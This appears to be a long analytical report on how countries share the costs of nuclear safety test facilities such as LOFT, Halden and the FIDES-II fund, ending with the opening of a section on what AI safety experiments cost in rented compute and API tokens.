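The operators called off the first attempt at the December 1984 test because an instrument wrongly indicated that a valve had failed to open. On the second attempt, gas trapped in an emergency water line expanded as the pressure fell and pushed a little water into the reactor too early. The planners had wanted most of the 22 pressurised rods in the central bundle to burst, but only eight did. The researchers could still measure how iodine, caesium and the radioactive gases divided between the cooling circuit and the tank, and one of the new codes was good enough to calculate the effect of the stray water.

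Because the eighth test would be LOFT's last, the members could damage the core more severely than an owner who needed it again would have allowed, within limits set by safety and cleanup costs. They argued about the test conditions for a long time and were still making important changes in May 1985, two months before the test. The original proposal had mentioned fuel temperatures of about 1,530 °C. During the test, the central bundle spent more than four and a half minutes above about 1,830 °C, and parts of it probably passed 2,500 °C.

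The most important finding was that the returning emergency water made the damage worse before quickly cooling the core. A shortage of steam had limited the reaction between steam and hot zirconium. The water supplied more steam, which sped up the reaction and made the fuel hotter than at any earlier point in the test. About 80 per cent of the hydrogen appeared during this stage. The bundle released between 2 and 5 per cent of its fission products while heating up and another 14 per cent during the reflooding. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the fission products reached the tank.

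The fuel was a weak point because it was almost new. Its planned exposure was 250 megawatt-days per tonne, compared with about 30,000 for fuel in a commercial reactor, so its proportions of iodine and caesium were unrealistic. High exposure had never been possible in LOFT, and the review that led to Option 5 set the low target. Some specialists argued for adding non-radioactive substitutes for the missing fission products. The members decided against this, partly because they were too unsure how the substitutes would behave and would have only one attempt.

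The test could not be repeated. It had partly melted the central bundle and increased the cost of the cleanup, the programme had no more reactor tests to pay for, and there was no comparable reactor to move to.

### The extension and the end of LOFT

The last test proved even more valuable for studying how fuel melts than for its data on fission products. But under Option 5, the members had cut the examinations that would show how the fuel had melted. They now wanted to fill the damaged bundle with resin, saw it into about twenty slices and analyse the metal and chemistry of each, which would take about three years and cost another $3.5 million.

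The board looked for new members to pay for it, especially among countries that had taken part in the early discussions. France's offer was mainly in kind. It would provide the results of two tests in its PHEBUS reactor and cut up the bundle at its Saclay laboratory. The board declined because the PHEBUS results fell outside the agreement's main purpose, and the expense and delay of moving the work to France would have left only a small saving.

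The existing members eventually provided the money, helped by the Department of Energy's offer to cover the extra cleanup costs of the harsher final test, and finished the work at the end of 1989. With the extension, the shared budget comes to just under $95 million. Idaho National Laboratory gives $93 million for the test programme, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss-of-fluid Test (LOFT) Project* rounds the budget to about $100 million.

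The United States had spent more than $155 million on LOFT before the first test, in dollars worth more than those of the 1980s, and had run 36 experiments before the shared project added eight. The partners therefore never had to decide whether LOFT was worth building. Most of the eight shared experiments would probably not have happened without them, because the NRC had already turned down a longer programme of its own. The most likely exception is the October 1983 test, which came from the NRC's list and could have fitted into the limited testing the NRC still allowed. LOFT is good evidence that sharing can prolong the life of an expensive reactor after its owner has lost interest, but because one country built it, it is poor evidence that such reactors are too expensive for a single country to build.

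Sharing LOFT did not keep it open for long. The members agreed that it was irreplaceable, but according to the Nuclear Energy Agency the project could not find a way to keep it. The reactor was dismantled two decades later. Floerke, Borschel and Rhodes (2007), in *The Decontamination, Decommissioning, and Demolition of Loss-of-Fluid Test Reactor*, record that their company finished demolishing the building in October 2006, after dealing with historic preservation rules and the dangers of taking down the dome.

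## How members divide the bill

The first members of the LOFT project had to agree on their shares of the cost within months, with the reactor close to shutting down. Later organisers had precedents to follow, and in 2002 the CSNI gave them written guidelines for starting, financing and managing joint projects.

### The usual arrangement

The organisation that runs a facility normally starts the process, and its government takes a proposal to the CSNI. If the committee endorses it, experts from interested countries meet to comment on the planned tests. NEA staff then draft an agreement and invite countries to join. According to the NEA, the host country typically pays half of the programme's cost and the other members share the rest. Each member's commitment has a fixed limit in money and time.

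Members usually pay small sums. Excluding Halden, LOFT and the French test reactor CABRI, the projects the NEA counted up to 2011 lasted four years on average and cost about €4 million each. An average project had fifteen participants: seven safety organisations, six research organisations and two from industry. If the host paid half and the other fourteen split the rest equally, each of them would owe about €140,000, or €36,000 a year, which is less than an engineer's salary.

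The host gets help keeping its facility and staff available for questions it expects to have later. The members get data without building anything, and some say over the tests. In some projects, the host leaves the last one or two tests for the members to design once they have seen the earlier results.

### The FIDES-II fund

Members of FIDES-II, the successor to the Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES), instead pay into one fund and use it for experiments at several reactors. FIDES-II is the largest current example of cost-sharing on test reactors. The original framework came out of a series of workshops that the NEA held after Norway closed the Halden reactor in June 2018, which left Halden's users with no obvious single replacement.

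Under the NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II*, which took effect in October 2022, a "core group" with a special interest in an experiment proposes it to a governing board. The group includes the reactor's operator and must make its own contribution, in money or in kind. If the board approves the experiment, the framework's fund pays part of the cost.

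The fund supports nine of these programmes. One, at the BR2 reactor in Belgium, slowly raises the power of a fuel rod until the centre of the fuel begins to melt. Another, at the Czech LVR-15 reactor, measures how new kinds of cladding deform under radiation. A third, run mostly in Idaho, subjects long-used fuel to sudden surges of power.

In all, 28 organisations pledged €27.1 million over two three-year periods, the second of which ends in March 2027.

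| Country | Who pays (€ million) | Total (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NRC, the regulator, 3.84; EPRI, for the electricity companies, 1.15; Department of Energy 1.05 | 6.04 | 22.3% |
| France | EDF, an electricity company, 2.90; Framatome, a fuel maker, 0.92; IRSN, a safety institute, 0.77; CEA, a laboratory, 0.52 | 5.11 | 18.9% |
| Japan | NRA, the regulator, 2.16; CRIEPI, for the electricity companies, 1.93; JAEA, a laboratory, 0.23; Mitsubishi Heavy Industries 0.23 | 4.54 | 16.7% |
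| United Kingdom | National Nuclear Laboratory | 1.54 | 5.7% |
| Finland | Economics ministry | 1.26 | 4.7% |
| Switzerland | The regulator and a laboratory, jointly | 1.24 | 4.6% |
| Germany | GRS, a safety institute | 1.20 | 4.4% |
| South Korea | KHNP, an electricity company, 0.64; KNF, a fuel maker, 0.35; KAERI, a laboratory, 0.07 | 1.06 | 3.9% |
| Sweden | Westinghouse Electric Sweden, a fuel maker | 0.97 | 3.6% |
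| Spain | CIEMAT, a laboratory | 0.92 | 3.4% |
| Czechia | Two research centres, jointly, 0.60; ALVEL, a fuel company, 0.20 | 0.81 | 3.0% |
| Belgium | SCK CEN, a laboratory | 0.80 | 2.9% |
| Netherlands | NRG, a laboratory | 0.75 | 2.8% |
| Hungary | Centre for Energy Research | 0.67 | 2.5% |
| European Commission | Joint Research Centre | 0.20 | 0.7% |

The NRC pays the most, €3.84 million or 14 per cent of the €27.1 million total, and gets access to about €7 worth of jointly funded work for each euro it contributes. The Korean laboratory KAERI pays the least, €70,000, and gets access to nearly €390 worth of work per euro. These ratios overstate the benefit because no member would have commissioned all nine programmes alone. The NRC saves only what it would have spent on tests of its own, which is probably a good deal less than €27.1 million.

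About 89 per cent of the planned spending goes to the experiments. The NEA charges €2.04 million, or 7.5 per cent, for coordination and administrative support. This charge is the visible part of K, the coordination cost in the sharing formula. Members pay the rest of K from their own budgets, through staff time and travel. According to the NEA (2026), 70 people travelled to Belgium for one week of meetings in April 2026, and another 15 joined online.

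Of the 26 payments (two pairs of organisations pay jointly), 18 stayed the same between the two periods, seven rose by exactly 10 per cent and Spain's fell by half. Total fees rose by only 0.5 per cent, while the number of programmes went from four to nine. Part of the money for the extra programmes came from savings in the first period, when members were due to pay €13.5 million but planned to spend only €11.0 million, leaving about €2.5 million for the second.

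Members might find it hard to increase their fees. The NEA (2024) reported that government organisations fund most of its joint safety projects and doubted they could spend more to join additional ones. The NEA wants industry to contribute a larger share. In FIDES-II, electricity companies, their research institutes, and fuel and reactor companies already provide about a third of the money.

### The contributions outside the fund

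The €27.1 million leaves out whatever the core groups add to their own experiments. The NEA valued the first period's work at about €24 million in *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)* (2022), and the second period's at about €30 million in the current version. The total of about €54 million is twice what the members pledged. The NEA does not say who covers the difference, but the core groups are the most likely source, since they have to contribute to their own programmes. If so, FIDES-II comes close to the usual arrangement in which the host pays half, except that a different team acts as host for each experiment.

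Some of these contributions are in kind. Westinghouse provides long-used fuel for the power surge tests. EPRI and the French laboratory CEA supply steels for an experiment on how metal parts lose their tension in a reactor.

Many members find it easier to contribute in kind than in cash, but in-kind contributions are harder to value. In the invented reactor used earlier to explain fixed costs, one more experiment cost $0.5 million, while the average cost with six a year was $3 million. If the owner gives an idle slot to a joint project, the gift costs it $0.5 million, but it could reasonably record the contribution as $3 million, the average cost of an experiment there. Its contribution appears six times as large under the second method as under the first. The estimate that the core groups cover half the cost of FIDES-II depends on which method they used.

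A member can also leave with six months' notice, and must withdraw if it cannot get the money from its government and nobody finds another source. A reactor owner deciding whether to keep its staff for another ten years therefore has only conditional pledges, for three years at most. The NEA concluded in 2024 that most nuclear safety research facilities need long-term international financial commitments.

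### Why rival companies pay into the same fund

Framatome and Westinghouse compete to sell fuel to power stations, yet each agreed to pay €460,900 in the first period. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and KNF, which also sell fuel, pay too. William Magwood, the NEA's director-general, said in 2023 that "so many things" could be "done together even in a competitive environment". EPRI said the projects let it "leverage our members' research dollars". Neither explains what a fuel maker gains by paying for research that its rivals will see.

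Fuel manufacturers may be willing to share the cost of the power surge tests because the results could help all of them. Earlier tests mostly used heavily corroded cladding and surges lasting 5 to 30 milliseconds, whereas 30 to 80 milliseconds would be more likely in a power station. Corrosion and short surges both make the fuel easier to break. If modern cladding does better under realistic conditions, regulators may be able to relax a limit that applies to every manufacturer's fuel. All the manufacturers could then sell fuel that their customers can use for longer, and none would gain an advantage over the others. Regulators may also find a result more persuasive if they helped to pay for and design the test than if it came from a manufacturer's own laboratory.

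The cladding experiment in Czechia is more awkward for the companies because it could show that one company's product is worse than another's. It exposes sixteen samples to the same conditions so that researchers can compare the materials directly. Westinghouse still expressed interest at the planning stage. It may have expected to do well, or it may have had few other places to test its cladding, since France, Japan and Canada had also closed major test reactors.

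The agreement limits what rivals can learn and how they can use it. Companies keep the intellectual property they had before joining and can mark other information as confidential. The results of an experiment belong to its core group, and the other members may use them only for internal research and development. The fees are also low for a large company, with Framatome paying about €150,000 a year.

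### Who decides how to spend the money

Each member has one seat on the governing board, which tries to decide by consensus, meaning that nobody objects before a deadline. If that fails, a decision needs the support of members that contribute at least two-thirds of the fund. The organisations behind the ten largest payments contribute just over two-thirds, so they could pass a decision that all the others opposed. The three American members together contribute 22 per cent, too little to block a decision alone. But any two of the United States, France and Japan could block one if all their organisations voted together, because each pair pays more than a third.

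The board allocates the fund and approves experiments under this rule. It must agree unanimously to admit a member, change anyone's contribution or alter the programme's purpose. A large contributor can therefore help decide which reactor gets the money, but it can't make a small contributor pay more.

In-kind contributions do not count towards the two-thirds, but they can count in decisions about a single experiment if the board sets up an advisory group for it. When the group cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of members providing at least 75 per cent of that experiment's budget, which includes the core group's in-kind contributions. A team that provides a reactor and rare fuel but pays a small fee may therefore have a good deal of influence over its own test and very little over the rest of the programme.

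### Do those who value the results most pay more than their share?

The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser set out the classic theory of how allies divide a bill in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), with NATO as their main case. Each ally decides how much to spend on defence, taking into account the protection it already gets from the others. A small ally soon finds that more spending is not worth it. A large ally has more to protect, so it keeps spending after the others have stopped and pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger fraction of their income on defence.

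The same reasoning applies to experiments. In this invented example, each test costs €2.2 million and two countries would value a series of three as follows.

| Test | Value to large country (€ million) | Value to small country (€ million) | Combined value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Third | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

If the countries do not negotiate, the large one pays for the first two tests because each is worth more to it than the €2.2 million it costs. The small one pays nothing and gets a quarter of the benefit. Nobody pays for the third test, although it is worth €2.4 million to them together. They can solve both problems by agreeing to split every bill 75 to 25. The large country would then pay €1.65 million for a third test worth €1.8 million to it, and the small one €0.55 million for a test worth €0.6 million to it. Olson and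 Zeckhauser likewise saw sharing the cost of each additional unit as a way to get allies to provide more.

Countries with large nuclear industries pay less to FIDES-II for each reactor they operate than countries with small ones. If the theory applied directly, they would pay more. Over the two periods, the United States pays about €65,000 for each of its more than 90 power reactors, France pays about €90,000 for each, and South Korea, with about 26 reactors, pays roughly €40,000 for each. Finland pays about €250,000 for each of its five, and the Netherlands about €750,000 for its only one. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023 and still pledged €1.2 million.

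The number of reactors is a crude measure of what the results are worth to a country, because a regulator responsible for one reactor needs to know when its fuel will fail just as much as a regulator responsible for fifty. Still, nothing in the fees suggests that large countries are paying for small ones. That is probably because the members negotiated their contributions together and can exclude anyone who refuses to pay, whereas the allies Olson and Zeckhauser described chose their spending separately and protected one another regardless of what each spent.

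The theory may better explain payments made outside the fund. Core groups are by definition the members with a special interest in an experiment, and they pay extra for it. But they also receive most of the fund. The four programmes that run mainly in American reactors are due to receive about €12.2 million from it, while American members pay €6.0 million in fees. Two Czech programmes are due to receive about €4.7 million, nearly six times what the Czech members pay in. Finding out whether the hosts pay more than their share would require knowing how much they spend on each experiment beyond what they receive from the fund.

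### How secrecy discourages free riding

Like other NEA projects, FIDES-II discourages free riding by initially withholding its results from outsiders, who would otherwise benefit without paying. Unless the board chooses a different length of time, this restriction lasts nine years from the agreement's entry into force, until October 2031. Many of the planned tests fall in the project's second period, so the delay for their results would be closer to five or six years than to nine. Once the restriction ends, the NEA will give the results to its member countries on request.

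Let V be what the results are worth to a country now and W what they will be worth when the secrecy ends. If the project will happen with or without that country, it gains by joining only when:

fee < V − W

Suppose the results are worth €1 million today and lose a fifth of their value each year. If the members keep them secret for three years, the results will still be worth about €0.51 million when released, so the country would pay at most €0.49 million to have them now. If the members keep them secret for six years, the results will be worth about €0.26 million when released, so the members could charge up to €0.74 million.

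However, it does not stop a country from understating what the results are worth to it, because every member has access to them whatever fee it pays. The unanimity rule helps, since any existing member can reject a newcomer whose offer is too low. Outsiders also cannot influence the tests or send staff to work on them, and releasing the data later does not make up for this.

Until a project's results are released, a regulator outside it may have to make decisions without evidence that already exists. Secrecy also works against one of the main reasons for joint research, which is to get countries to agree on what is safe. The NEA recognised in 2012 that its member countries cannot all agree unless they all have the results. The CSNI has encouraged projects to release some data early for comparisons of computer codes. Similarly, FIDES-II now lets people outside the programme join its modelling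 exercises when these use non-proprietary data, according to the NEA's *FIDES II meeting, October 2025* (2025).

### After March 2027

The present agreement runs until 31 March 2027. It allowed one extension of up to three years, which the members used in 2024. To extend it again, every member must approve an amendment in writing.

The members have been planning for a third period since at least October 2024, when three more facilities presented their capabilities to them (NEA, *A look inside a robust platform for fuel and materials research*, 2024). A year later the members agreed to rank the proposals competitively. In April 2026 the governing board used that ranking to consider several possible programmes and decided what to do from April 2027. The NEA's account of the meeting does not name the chosen experiments or give the new fees. Research Centre Řež, which operates the Czech reactor,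 expects new projects on both existing and advanced reactors (*Czech contribution to international collaboration on irradiation experiments*). If fees stay as flat as they did between the first two periods, any reactors that join will compete for the same money, and the hosts will have to cover more of the cost themselves.

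## Where cost explains sharing and where it does not

The most expensive facilities have generally attracted the most shared money, as expected if countries share facilities because one country cannot afford them alone. If that is the reason, partners should also join during construction, when the bill is largest, but they rarely have.

| Facility | Who built it | Who ran it | Who paid for the shared work | Outcome |
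|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOFT, test reactor | United States | A contractor for the US government | Ten countries | Closed after the shared tests |
| Halden, test reactor | Norway | Norway's Institute for Energy Technology | Norway 30–35%, other members the rest | Closed in 2018 |
| CABRI, test reactor | France | The French laboratory CEA | Twelve countries, including France | Still in use in 2021 |
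| PHEBUS, test reactor | France | CEA | France, the European Commission and several other countries, outside the NEA | Closed |
| PANDA, steam and gas vessels | Switzerland | Paul Scherrer Institute | Switzerland and other project members | At risk in 2001 and 2021, still in use |
| PKL, integral test facility | German industry | Framatome | Germany and other project members | At risk in 2001 and 2021 |
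| SPES, integral test facility | Italy | An Italian company, SIET | Nobody | Not rescued |
| Jules Horowitz, test reactor | France, with foreign partners | CEA | French partners about 80%, others about 20% | Unfinished |

### PANDA and PKL

In 2001 the experts advising the CSNI expected three rigs for studying coolant flow to close within a year or two. They ranked PANDA first for rescue, PKL second and SPES third. Researchers use PANDA's large connected vessels to study how steam and gases mix inside a containment building. PKL, in Erlangen, is owned and operated by a company, Framatome, according to the NEA's *Primary Coolant Loop Test Facility (PKL) Project* (2021).

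The CSNI set up a joint project called SETH to use the PANDA and PKL test rigs. NEA (2021) lists Belgium, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Japan and South Korea among SETH's members. PANDA was then used for a second SETH project, with tests from October 2007 to November 2010, and later for two projects called HYMERES. After SETH, PKL had four more projects of its own.

None of this made either rig secure. In 2007 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) again listed PANDA as in danger, and it listed PKL as in danger in one table and safe in another. In 2021 the NEA thought both might close by 2024. According to the NEA, PANDA's members met in November 2025, extended their current project to the end of June 2026 and discussed a successor lasting until 2029. The rigs are insecure partly because they depend on projects of three or four years. They are never far from the end of their funding, so reviewers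 will often judge them at risk even when they are doing well.

Joint projects involve small sums. NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011) gives the budget and members of every joint project then under way. The PKL project of 2008 to 2011 had a budget of €3.9 million, or about €1 million a year, and 14 member countries. That is close to the rig's running cost, which the CSNI's experts had estimated at $1 million to $2 million a year. If Germany paid half, as hosts usually do, the other 13 countries each paid an average of about €40,000 a year.

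Foreign money probably covered even less of the cost of LSTF, the Japanese integral test facility. Its ROSA-2 project, which ran from 2009 to 2012, had a budget of €2.7 million, or a little under €0.8 million a year. The experts had put the facility's running cost at more than $2 million a year, so the budget could have covered only about half of it. If Japan also paid half of the budget, the foreign partners covered about a quarter of the running cost at most.

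Such small payments can save a facility because the partners do not have to replace the host. They only need to cover the gap between the cost of keeping the facility open and what it is still worth to the host:

gap = A − H

Here A is the yearly cost that the owner would avoid by closing the facility, and H is the yearly value to the host of keeping it, including jobs, skills and results. Suppose a rig costs €1.5 million a year to keep open and is worth €1.2 million a year to its host. The host will close it without outside help, but €0.3 million a year from abroad, a fifth of the cost, is enough to keep it open. The facility's total cost matters less here than the gap between that cost and the facility's value to the host.

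### SPES and other rigs without partners

Italy shut its last nuclear power stations in 1990, so SPES, a test facility in Piacenza that modeled a pressurized water reactor, was probably worth little to the Italian government a decade later. If so, the gap between its cost and its value to Italy was nearly the whole cost. In 2001 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's experts said they would propose international action for an important facility even if its host was not supportive at first. They did propose it for SPES, but no international action followed.

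Italy was still willing to pay for results. It joined SETH, which used the Swiss and German rigs, and later the 2008 PKL project. If Germany paid half of that project's €3.9 million, its share was €1.95 million, while the other members paid an average of €150,000. Under the usual arrangement, a country that wants the data but has little other use for a rig is much better off as a member than as a host. This may be part of why hosts are hard to find.

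RD-14M, the Canadian heavy-water rig, closed in 2019 for a different reason. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Canada's nuclear industry and its regulator agreed that no outstanding safety question justified keeping it. In 2007 it had scored higher than any other coolant-flow rig for its ability to help answer the questions open at the time, but by 2019 the Canadians no longer thought those questions worth the expense.

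Two American university rigs, APEX in Oregon and PUMA in Indiana, were in danger of closing in 2007 but were still running in 2021, without a joint project to save them. The review attributed this to strong support from industry. They were among the cheapest facilities on the CSNI's list, each costing less than $1 million a year to run. That fits the cost explanation, since a national sponsor can more easily cover a small funding gap on its own.

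### PHEBUS and CABRI

High cost can also count against sharing a facility, as it did with the French reactor PHEBUS. Researchers used it to overheat reactor fuel until it melted, then followed the fission products through a model of the cooling circuit and containment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wanted to preserve the reactor in 2007, but the experts ruled out a CSNI joint programme because of its running cost and the time needed to plan experiments. They left it to the French authorities to propose a programme, and France later closed the reactor.

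Countries had already shared PHEBUS, however. Between 1993 and 2004, France and the European Commission led a programme of five large tests there on melting fuel and fission products, and the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland took part. In 2001 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency named it, with Halden and LOFT, as a successful example of an international centre built around a major facility. The Commission had its own research budget, whereas the CSNI had to collect contributions from many organisations, most of them small. The difficulty in 2007 may have had as much to do with who was organising the programme as with its cost.

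The NEA could raise large sums when the host was committed, as it did for CABRI, another French test reactor, which researchers use to put fuel through sudden surges of power. According to NEA News, CABRI's joint project had a budget of about €74 million from 2000 to 2015, shared by 12 countries. That is roughly €4.6 million a year, more than four times the budget of the PKL project. The work included tests in water at the pressure and temperature of a power station, and further tests in a Japanese reactor. PHEBUS may have been more expensive still, but Halden also cost far more than CABRI and had more members, so there is no obvious price above which sharing stops.

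### The Jules Horowitz Reactor

The Jules Horowitz Reactor, at Cadarache in southern France, is the main example of countries sharing the cost of building a test reactor. Construction began in 2007. The original estimate was about €500 million, and the builders expected to start the reactor in 2014. CEA agreed to pay half, the electricity company EDF 20 per cent and the reactor maker Areva 10 per cent. Research organisations from other countries and the European Commission took most of the remaining fifth, in return for access in proportion to what they paid.

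At the original estimate, a 2 per cent share would have cost €10 million, about 67 times the €150,000 that the average member other than Germany would have paid towards the 2008 PKL project. Most of the €10 million was due years before the first result.

The cost has since grown to several times the estimate. In 2021 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency still expected the reactor to start by the mid-2020s. In 2023 the French government set a target of 2032 to 2034. A partner that joined to answer a question it had in 2014 will have waited about twenty years. LOFT also became much more expensive during construction, but its foreign partners joined afterwards and knew what they were joining.

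France could probably have afforded the reactor without partners. It agreed to pay four-fifths of the original price and carried on after the cost had grown to several times that amount. Its decision to continue does not prove that it would have started alone, since a government deciding whether to finish a reactor compares the reactor's value only with the remaining cost. But the foreign partners' fifth of the original price was small compared with the overrun that France later accepted.

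The NEA's *CSNI Collective Statement on Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2008) called building and running facilities for the next generation of reactors a "formidable task" for which cost-sharing would be essential. Most new capacity for existing reactors has nevertheless come from single countries. The United States restarted TREAT, a reactor that produces short bursts of power, and South Korea built a rig that took over part of the work of a closed Swiss one. Canada and France developed new equipment for joint projects on iodine and other fission products, so the prospect of partners probably influenced what they built.

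### Halden with and without its reactor

Halden came closer than most test reactors to being a shared facility from the start. Norway built it, and the joint project began about a year before the reactor first ran. According to NEA News, 18 countries shared a budget of about €43 million for Halden's 2009 to 2011 programme. Norway usually paid between 30 and 35 per cent. At that rate, it would have paid between €13 million and €15 million over the three years, and the other 17 countries would have paid an average of slightly under €0.6 million a year.

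Cost explains well why many of the 17 joined. Hungary or Finland could not run a test reactor for €0.6 million a year, or even several times that. Cost explains less well why France, Japan and the United States joined, since they had their own test reactors. They may have wanted Halden's long experience in fitting instruments to fuel rods and taking measurements while the reactor ran.

Norway has never had a nuclear power station, so its own reasons had little to do with domestic reactor safety. The reactor gave it a research industry, skilled jobs and contracts with foreign companies. In the gap formula, H for Norway consisted mostly of these benefits. They might have justified a share of the running cost, but a major repair was harder to justify.

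The reactor shut down in March 2018 because of a faulty valve, and in June the institute's board decided not to restart it. The reactor was almost sixty years old, its licence was due to expire in 2020, and the institute was short of money. Repairs and a new licence would have raised A, while members committed for only three years at a time. Norway paid a smaller share than the usual host, which pays half, but it still closed the reactor. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that ageing reactors need substantial national support to be refurbished or kept running.

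The closure also gives a rough test of what had held the members together. Halden's programme had always included work on control rooms and human error, which needed simulators, not a reactor. This work continued as a shared programme with NOK 150 million (about €14 million) over three years. Per year, that is roughly a third of the whole Halden programme's budget a decade earlier, without adjusting for inflation, and about three times as much as any joint project in the 2011 list that did not use a test reactor.

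A simulator is much cheaper than a reactor, and many countries have their own for training operators. If members had shared Halden only because of the reactor, they would have had little reason to keep paying for the simulator work. They probably valued the team and its records of past experiments. Studies of how operators behave also need operators, and Norway has no nuclear power stations to supply them, so the work depended on foreign crews from the beginning.

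### How many facilities closed

About 35 per cent of the facilities in the main nuclear fields listed in the 2001 review had closed by the 2007 review. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives the period as five years in one place and six in another, so an average of 7 or 8 per cent of the remaining facilities closed each year. At that rate, half of them would close in eight to ten years. The experts accepted that some closures were appropriate, so the 35 per cent includes facilities that had finished their work.

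Over the same period, the CSNI's joint projects preserved five facilities that the experts considered important. It is hard to tell how many would have survived anyway, because the CSNI helped only where the host was willing to contribute, and such facilities are less likely to close.

The 2007 review also named 12 facilities that might close within two years. Their later history, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reported it in 2021, was mixed:

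- At least five had closed: PHEBUS, two Canadian facilities for studying hydrogen combustion, a German one for molten fuel and a Swiss one for radioactive particles.
- PANDA, PKL and QUENCH, a German rig for overheated fuel rods, were open and had joint projects running or planned.
- APEX, PUMA and VULCANO, a facility for studying molten fuel, were open without relying on NEA projects. VULCANO had work from national and European Union programmes.

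About half of the facilities known to have survived did not need the NEA to organise their funding. There are too few facilities to show how much a joint project improves a facility's chances of staying open, but these cases do show that sharing was only one of several ways to keep one open.

Closures also made it harder to rely on the remaining facilities. In 2007 the experts had just cut their goal to one coolant-flow rig per reactor type worldwide. They recommended no action for PKL because LSTF could do similar work and was not at risk. By 2021 both PKL and LSTF were at risk. Canada closed its NRU test reactor in the same year that Halden shut, and Japan's main reactor for testing materials also closed. FIDES-II only partly replaced Halden because it does not build new reactors.

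### Databases that cost very little

Nine of the 21 joint projects in NEA News' list were databases or information exchanges with no large test facility. The cheapest, on the ageing of electrical cables, cost €40,000 a year for four countries. A database of fires at nuclear plants cost about €84,000 a year for 12 countries, or €7,000 each. The project with the most members, a system for comparing workers' radiation doses, had 28 countries and cost about €450,000 a year.

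Any of these countries could have paid for a database alone. What it could not buy was other countries' experience. One project collects common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables several safety components that should fail independently. Such failures are rare, so one country sees too few of them to estimate how often they happen. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the relative uncertainty in that rate after n events is about:

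1 / √n

Suppose each of the project's 11 member countries has recorded four events. An estimate based on one country's events has an uncertainty of about 50 per cent, while one based on all 44 has an uncertainty of about 15 per cent. The real improvement is smaller because plants differ and countries record failures differently, but a country could not achieve it by spending more money at home.

A new member of a test reactor project mainly reduces the bill for the others, but a new member of a shared database also adds data, so the results become more valuable as the group grows. Sharing a database would make sense even if it cost nothing to run.

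### Evidence, skills and falling budgets

Some shared experiments were also cheap enough for one country to fund alone. A project on how iodine behaves inside a containment building, which ran from 2011 to 2014, had a budget of €0.9 million across ten countries, or €30,000 a year each. One of its aims was a common understanding of how to apply results from small studies to a full-sized reactor, which no country could have reached by itself. A shared interpretation matters when a manufacturer sells the same reactor in several countries and each regulator has to judge it separately.

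Sharing also helps to keep specialists. The NEA has described the members of its committees and working groups as "excellent sources of tacit knowledge", which people pick up through practice and rarely write down. The CSNI considers joint projects an effective way to pass knowledge from experienced specialists to younger engineers. PANDA's project is also a pilot for an NEA training scheme. FIDES-II exists to pay for experiments, but it also aims to maintain and develop expertise in testing fuel and materials inside reactors, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA meeting focuses on irradiation experiments* (2025). The preamble to its agreement, which the NEA drew up with the members, lists maintaining experimental capacity before sharing costs.

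Statements of this kind are weak evidence, because an organisation that runs joint projects has reason to list as many benefits as possible. Countries' spending is better evidence. Italy and Norway had no power reactors, yet both joined an American project that tested full-length models of power-station fuel assemblies from 2009 to 2012. Neither needed the results to license a plant at home. They seem more likely to have joined to keep a few specialists in touch with current work.

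Sharing also had political reasons. The 2001 review covered Russian facilities partly because they offered good experiments at an attractive price. But the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also saw joint work as a way to safeguard Russia's nuclear laboratories, as part of Western support for nuclear safety in the former Soviet Union. One of the projects that followed the review's advice continued a Russian programme on molten reactor fuel.

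The cost explanation usually includes falling budgets, but these can make a facility harder to fund even if it has not become more expensive. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced its 2001 review by saying major facilities faced tighter budgets and many were closing. Private companies had not necessarily made up for the cuts in government research. Few countries were ordering new power stations, so manufacturers also had less reason to pay for experiments. By 2008 the CSNI thought operating experience had left rather few open questions about existing reactors.

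The timing fits this explanation better than one based on price alone. Germany and Switzerland had built and run their rigs before SETH, and there is no sign that the rigs suddenly became much more expensive to run around 2001. Their owners had become less willing to spend money on them. High fixed costs made the rigs vulnerable when budgets fell, as had happened with LOFT.

### How far cost explains the pattern

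Counting projects and counting money give different answers. The table divides each budget in the 2011 list evenly over the years it covered.

| Kind of joint project | Number of projects | Budget (€ million a year) | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in test reactors | 3 | 20.5 | 67% |
| Other experiments | 9 | 8.7 | 28% |
| Databases and information exchanges | 9 | 1.5 | 5% |

Three test reactors, at Halden, at Cadarache and in Japan, received two-thirds of the shared money. Cost is enough to explain why most members joined these reactor projects, because they wanted results from a kind of facility they did not have and would not have built themselves. But cost cannot explain the nine databases, which made up over two-fifths of the projects and a twentieth of the spending.

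The other experiments fall in between. Their average budget was just under €1 million a year, which most host countries could have paid. Cost mattered because the hosts no longer valued the results enough to pay for them alone, and a modest contribution from abroad was often enough to keep a rig open. A shared interpretation of the results and the chance to train specialists made the partners more willing to contribute.

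The usual explanation, that countries share facilities because they are expensive, is weakest for construction. Except for the Jules Horowitz Reactor, each facility compared here was built by a single country, generally for its own reasons, and other countries joined later. Even for Jules Horowitz, one country agreed to pay about four-fifths of the cost.

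## What AI safety experiments cost in compute

The cost of keeping a test reactor open gave countries a reason to share it, even when one of them had built it alone. Most AI safety researchers don't have a similar reason, because they can rent the equipment they need in small amounts. Several recent studies used less than $50,000 of compute, but an experiment that needed its own frontier training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

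### How researchers pay

Researchers who run a model themselves usually rent chips by the hour. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, are common choices. In Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of what evaluations cost, an hour on one H100 is priced at $2.50. The bill is then:

cost = chips × hours × hourly price

Researchers who test a closed model generally pay its developer by the token, which is a word or part of a word:

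cost = tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price

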